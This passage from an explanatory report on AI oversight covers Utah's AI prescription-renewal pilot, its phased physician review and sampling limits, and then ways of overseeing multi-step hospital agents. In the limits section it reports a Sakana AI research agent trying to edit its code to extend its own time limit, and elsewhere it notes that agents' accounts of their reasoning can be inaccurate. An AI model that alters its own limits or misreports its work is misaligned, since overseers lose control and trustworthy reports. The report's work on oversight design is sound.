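| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | A3 |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A3 |

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the first two limits apply separately to each group of medicines.

This is a sensible way to delegate gradually, but the contract ties each phase to a number of patients. It lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score the AI must reach before the checks relax. The state can add safeguards or end the agreement at any time, so the arrangement depends heavily on how closely the state examines the results.

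The monthly sample could also miss a serious problem. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and 10 are unsafe. A random 5% sample would miss all 10 in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would miss them all in about 35%. Reviewers could improve their chances of finding unsafe renewals by checking more renewals of the riskiest medicines and fewer of the others.

From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its data for the state. The agreement rate doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were. The lack of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety, because a patient who stays on the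 wrong dose may not connect a later illness with the renewal.

The sharpest criticism is that the AI may not have patients' blood test results. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely. Under the contract, the AI asks patients about their tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public sign that it can access the results. They write that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

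The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a fair test would compare the pilot with those renewals, but the pilot does not randomly assign any patients to ordinary renewal. About three months after the launch, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

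In October, Utah authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). This review keeps the riskier step of starting a medicine at A2. The state's new pilots will also have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

### Agents that take many actions

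A renewal is a single action that a doctor could approve, but an AI agent plans and carries out many actions to reach a goal, such as arranging a patient's discharge. Approving every step soon becomes impractical, even though it might seem the safest way to oversee an agent. If an agent took 40 steps per patient and discharged 25 patients a day, a nurse who spent 15 seconds on each approval would need more than four hours a day.

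*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes how much a human overseer may have to check. Researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, far longer than looking up the answer.

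Checking only the final result is quicker but can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer was within the accepted range, but it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

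Each step can also look reasonable while the whole task goes wrong. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. An agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong frame, even though its code runs without an error and its graphs look normal. Small error rates also add up. If discharging a patient takes 40 steps, each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about a third of discharges will contain at least one error.

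Passi and Singh consider three practices necessary: steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards. They want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share responsibility for oversight, instead of leaving it to individual users. A hospital could apply this to its discharge agent as follows:

- **Limits set beforehand.** The agent can read the chart, draft letters and book appointments, but it can't prescribe. The limits must be somewhere the agent can't change them. When experiments ran too long, a research agent made by the company Sakana AI tried to edit its code to extend its own time limit.
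- **Approval where it matters.** A doctor approves the few steps that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as stopping a blood thinner. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also places human oversight before such actions, instead of adding it as a final formality.
- **Signals a person can read quickly.** In the fly laboratory, a simple graph showed whether the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. The hospital could show a nurse the medicines before and after discharge side by side.
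- **Sampling and audit.** Staff examine a random selection of discharges in full, along with any that triggered a warning. They use logs of what the agent did, because its own account of its reasoning can be incomplete or wrong.
- **A way to stop it.** Named staff on every shift can halt the agent and withdraw its access.

Passi and Singh studied coding agents in a laboratory and did not test whether these measures catch more errors than approving each step. The hospital could test this by planting errors in simulated discharges and comparing how many errors each arrangement catches and how much staff time it takes.

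Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If a nurse halts it after it has cancelled a patient's appointment but before it has booked the new one, the patient may go without follow-up. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance who will find and finish the incomplete work, and make sure those people can still do it without the agent.
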